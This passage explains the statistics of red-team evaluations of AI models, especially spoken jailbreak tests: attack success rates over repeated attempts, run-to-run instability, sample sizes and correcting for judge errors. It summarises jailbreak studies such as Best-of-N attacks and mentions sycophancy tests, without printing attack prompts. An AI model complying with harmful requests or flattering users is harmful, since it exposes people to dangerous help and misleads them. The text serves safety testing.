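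### What to keep the same and what to record

| Aim | Keep the same | Change | Most important records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure chance variation in the answers | Recordings, model version, settings, judge | Nothing | Exact audio files, settings, time of each attempt, every raw answer |
| See whether the result holds for other voices or requests | Model version, settings, judge | Speaker, wording or request | Every audio file, who or what read it, a checked transcript |
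| See whether the service has changed | Recordings, settings, judge | Date and model version | Version name and date of each run, the old raw answers |

Testers should keep the audio files themselves, because a text-to-speech company may change its voices and the same text would then produce a different recording. They should also record the settings, including any typed instruction sent with the recording, the level of randomness and the maximum answer length. The raw answers they save should include error messages and calls that the service cut off, since a filter may have caused them.

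A model can change while its version name stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, left out commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Submitting harmful requests also frequently got the researchers' accounts suspended, and a run that stops halfway may cover an unrepresentative set of requests. One inexpensive precaution is to send the same few dozen recordings at the start and end of a study. A large difference in the results would suggest that the service changed during the study.

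A tester who has saved the raw answers from the earlier version of a service can have one judge score both versions. This avoids the change of raters that complicated Appen's comparison.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can show which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only under two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. In their medical analogy, a trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

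Red-team studies often make the mistake of comparing attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an older one. The older attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising.

Suppose a request has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that K attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

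any-of-K rate for one request = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The difference between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show that the new attack was better.

The any-of-K rate for a whole study is the average, over its requests, of the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If half of a study's 300 spoken requests never succeed and the other half succeed 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is 10%. Over ten attempts, each request in the second half has a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of succeeding at least once, so the any-of-10 rate is about 45%.

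Other sets of requests with the same one-shot rate give quite different results:

| Set of 300 requests | One-shot rate | Any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 always succeed, 270 never do | 10% | 10% |
| 150 succeed 20% of the time, 150 never do | 10% | 45% |
| All succeed 10% of the time | 10% | 65% |

The one-shot rate measures how often an attack succeeds when someone asks once. The any-of-K rate measures how often at least one of K attempts succeeds, so it reflects what a person willing to keep trying could get. Converting one rate into the other requires the results for each request. A study can report both if it states K.

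Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the counting rule matters by sending 100 typed harmful requests to an open model, Llama 2 13B Chat. They collected 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings, which differed mainly in how random the answers were. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the any-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the any-of-49 rate rose because a request with a small chance on each attempt has a large chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

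They also sent 160 undisguised requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high level of randomness. At least one of 50 attempts succeeded for 83% of the requests. For the same requests and model, an earlier study had reported success rates of 31% for a single attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from the extra attempts.

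The choice of requests can also make a success rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier study had treated as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would clearly be acceptable. A high success rate on these requests is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

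Such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the data others had logged weren't enough for a reanalysis.

### How much answers change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 typed harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four levels of randomness. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall result 92.5% of the time.

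Answers to requests for copyrighted material were much less stable than answers to other requests. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests got answers that varied that much. The overall figures may therefore overstate how unstable models are on requests for dangerous help.

Turning randomness off makes answers more repeatable, but Larsen still saw labels change for 5% to 12% of requests over five runs with it off. Tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change a word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The judge also caused some of the changes, including those for at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 7B requests whose label changed.

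There is little published evidence on repeated runs of speech attacks against commercial models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested altered recordings on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, OpenAI's Realtime API for GPT-4o, and the open model DiVA. When recordings that had already succeeded once were sent another 100 times, they succeeded only about 15% of the time on average, compared with 30% for typed attacks and 25% for images. The commercial services' answers varied even with randomness turned off.

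The 15% is an average for recordings that the researchers had altered and then selected because they worked, so it doesn't describe ordinary speech or any single product. Low repeatability should also be expected after such selection, as with the filtered prompts in AJailBench, and it doesn't make the overall rate unstable. In the example with 300 requests, only about six of the first run's 30 successes would succeed again, but other requests would succeed instead, keeping the rate near 10%.

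In a 2024 experiment by Yang and colleagues using ordinary spoken questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers in 0.4% of attempts, and 1.8% of questions drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts. The second figure would have been about 2.0% if no question had drawn more than one harmful answer, so Gemini's few failures were mostly on different questions. For SALMONN 13B, the rates were 68.8% and 75.3%. The second figure would have been over 99% if every question had been equally likely to draw a harmful answer, so the model must have failed on largely the same questions each time.

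Both studies used models from 2024, and neither shows how much a current voice product varies. Peng and colleagues tested repeatability in JALMBench by rerunning the judge, not the speech-input models. They had GPT-4o score 1,080 answers three times, and its verdicts differed for only 0.83% of them, though a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistakes.

### More requests or more runs

The one-shot rate in a study varies for two reasons. Another set of requests might have been easier or harder, and the same requests might have had better or worse luck. With n requests and K runs of each:

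variance of the average = (between + within ÷ K) ÷ n

"Between" is the variance in the underlying chance of success across requests, and "within" is the variance of a single attempt at a given request, averaged over the requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why only the "within" part shrinks with more runs. Attempting each request ten times gives a more precise estimate of its chance of success but doesn't make the set of requests more representative.

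In the example, half the requests have a chance of 0 and half a chance of 0.2. The between part is the average of the squared chances minus the square of the average, 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. An attempt with chance p has variance p(1 − p), so the within part is half of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average:

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
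| 300 requests, one run each | 300 | 1.7 points |
| 300 requests, ten runs each | 3,000 | 0.8 points |
| 300 requests, unlimited runs | – | 0.6 points |
| 3,000 different requests, one run each | 3,000 | 0.5 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so running 300 requests once would give roughly 10% ± 3.4 points. Running each request ten times halves the standard error, but running 3,000 different requests once each reduces it further for the same number of answers. A study that ran 300 requests ten times and treated the 3,000 answers as independent would wrongly report a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 0.8.

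Repeated runs are still necessary to measure the any-of-K rate or identify unstable requests. They also make sense when new requests are hard to collect. Rerunning a human recording costs a few cents, while making a new one requires a volunteer to read something unpleasant aloud.

Repeats also help when comparing two versions of a service. If both versions receive the same 300 recordings, the differences between requests largely cancel out. When nothing has changed, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 percentage points with one run each and 0.7 with ten. A rise from 10% to 13% could easily be chance with one run each, but would be hard to explain by chance with ten. The same applies when comparing typed and spoken requests.

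### Many voices, few requests

A study can have thousands of recordings but far fewer independent requests. Feng and colleagues made 8,320 recordings from 520 instructions for their emotion study. Each instruction had one neutral version and 15 emotional ones, covering five emotions at three intensities. If a model refuses an instruction in a neutral voice, it will probably refuse many of the other 15 too.

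Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per request, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. In the example, ρ is 0.01 ÷ 0.09, or 0.11, so ten runs give a design effect of 2, and the 3,000 answers carry as much information about the average as 1,500 independent ones. If ρ were 0.5 in Feng and colleagues' study, the 8,320 recordings would carry as much information as about 980 independent ones.

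Repeating the same words was the right way to compare emotions, but it would be a mistake to report the overall rate as if it came from 8,320 different requests.

A test needs enough speakers to support claims about how speakers affect results, however many requests it includes. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, with 100 maths questions in one synthetic voice and three human ones. GPT-4o-mini's audio version answered 95, 95, 95 and 97 questions correctly, so the choice of voice made little difference to accuracy. One measure of sycophancy ranged from 33% to 40%, but those percentages are consistent with counts as small as one answer out of three and two out of five. The comparison was a reasonable check for a fault in the synthetic voice, but it can't show how accents affect refusals because it used only three human speakers and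 included no safety test.

A change of voice may also affect the scores given by a judge that listens to the audio. When Ivry and Watanabe replaced one turn of a harmless dialogue with synthetic speech, the average safety score rose with every judge they tested this way, by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of this size could matter in a comparison of human and synthetic voices if the real difference is also small.

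### What a clean result proves

The usual standard error formula fails when a study finds no harmful answers, because it gives an error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and shows that they can also fail when questions come in related groups.

A model that sometimes fails can still pass every trial in a test. If it fails on 1% of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is 0.99^n. This chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

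Rarer failures need far more trials, as Kaur's figures show:

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

If a model had no failures on AdvBench's 520 requests, we could conclude at the same level of confidence that its failure rate is below 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. For one of RedVox's smaller languages, a test of 100 spoken requests with no failures would rule out only rates above 3%.

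Kaur argues that larger tests can't solve this problem for rare but catastrophic harms. Suppose a tester can run 100,000 trials and wants to know whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p. If p is below about 0.0014%, even a test with no failures won't halve the odds in favour of the higher rate. Developers would need other evidence that the model is safe. One confirmed harmful answer, however, proves that the model can produce it.

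The paper is a preprint by a single author, but the basic calculation is simple and, as Kaur notes, dates back to 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, and the calculation requires independent trials. For example, if 1% of all possible requests always succeed and the others never do, a tester who sends 300 different requests has a 5% chance of missing the problem. Sending 30 requests ten times each raises that chance to 74%, even though it also produces 300 answers.

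Messages within a conversation are even less independent. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial if the red teamer adapts each message to the model's last answer, so a hundred such messages in one persistent conversation count as a single trial.

Kaur cites the documents for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four failures on 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that fail. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so the published figures don't give the share of answers that fail, which is closer to what a user would experience.

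If none of 299 independent trials produces a successful attack, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%. Trials in which the model misunderstands the spoken request shouldn't count towards the 299. If a model understands 80% of its recordings, a tester has to send about 374 to get 299 useful trials.

### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every answer correctly. Two figures describe how well it does. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Adding the two kinds of flagged answer gives:

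observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and another language, but the judge misses more of them in the other language:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| TPR | 95% | 75% |
| FPR | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Harmless answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.5% | 4.5% |
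| Observed rate | 14% | 12% |

The model looks safer in the other language only because the judge is worse at reading it. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which one judge gave Claude 3 Haiku a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%) and another gave it a higher one (64% against 36%).

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this version, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

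true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (14 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5) for English and (12 − 5) ÷ (75 − 5) for the other language, and both equal 10%. A tester who measured the judge's errors only in English and used them for both languages would get 7.8% for the other language.

Another correction multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In the example, this gives 9.5% for English and 7.5% for the other language. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful answers the judge missed, so *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends it for judges that flag too many answers, not for those that miss many harmful ones. The paper found that a dedicated safety classifier flagged too many answers, while general language models often missed harmful ones.

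Measuring the judge's error rates requires human labels, and testers can easily label too few answers. Savoldi and colleagues checked 50 answers per language for RedVox. If 10% of answers were harmful, a random sample of 50 would contain about five harmful ones. A judge with a true TPR of 75% would flag all five 24% of the time, giving a measured TPR of 100%. Labelling more of the flagged answers would help, but testers must also sample unflagged ones, which include any harmful answers the judge missed.

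When the labels are few or the judge is poor, correcting the rate can make it less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have known this for decades. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies chance errors, by a factor of 1.1 in English and 1.4 in the other language. The corrected rate can be negative if the observed rate is below the estimated FPR. Reporting the raw rate, the error rates and the corrected rate together lets readers see how much the correction changes the result.

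False alarms matter most for models that seldom fail. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a scorer with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% would flag 5.9% of all answers, and about five in six of the flagged answers would be harmless.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. In the example with 300 requests, the English judge would raise the one-shot rate from 10% to 14%, but the any-of-10 rate from 45% to 66%. Even for a request that never succeeds, the judge has a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of ten harmless answers. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If it tends to repeat the same mistake on the same request, the increase will be smaller.

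*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in typed attacks on four open models. The researchers had people label 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people considered 78% of these answers harmless, although its text gives 78% as the share they considered harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts appeared strongest, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

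Four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on a balanced sample of these answers. This result doesn't show how well judges work in general, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged. It therefore left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong label. A safer approach is to have a person check every flagged answer before counting it as a success, as Hughes and colleagues did.

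Checking the flagged answers can't verify a result of zero failures, because there are none to check. If the judge catches 75% of harmful answers, excluding a 1% failure rate takes 398 trials with no flagged answers instead of 299. If it catches only 20%, it takes about 1,500. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a rate of 0% from such a judge doesn't show how high the true rate could be unless people have independently labelled some of the data. For speech tests, people who know the language should therefore read a random sample of the answers that the judge marked as safe.
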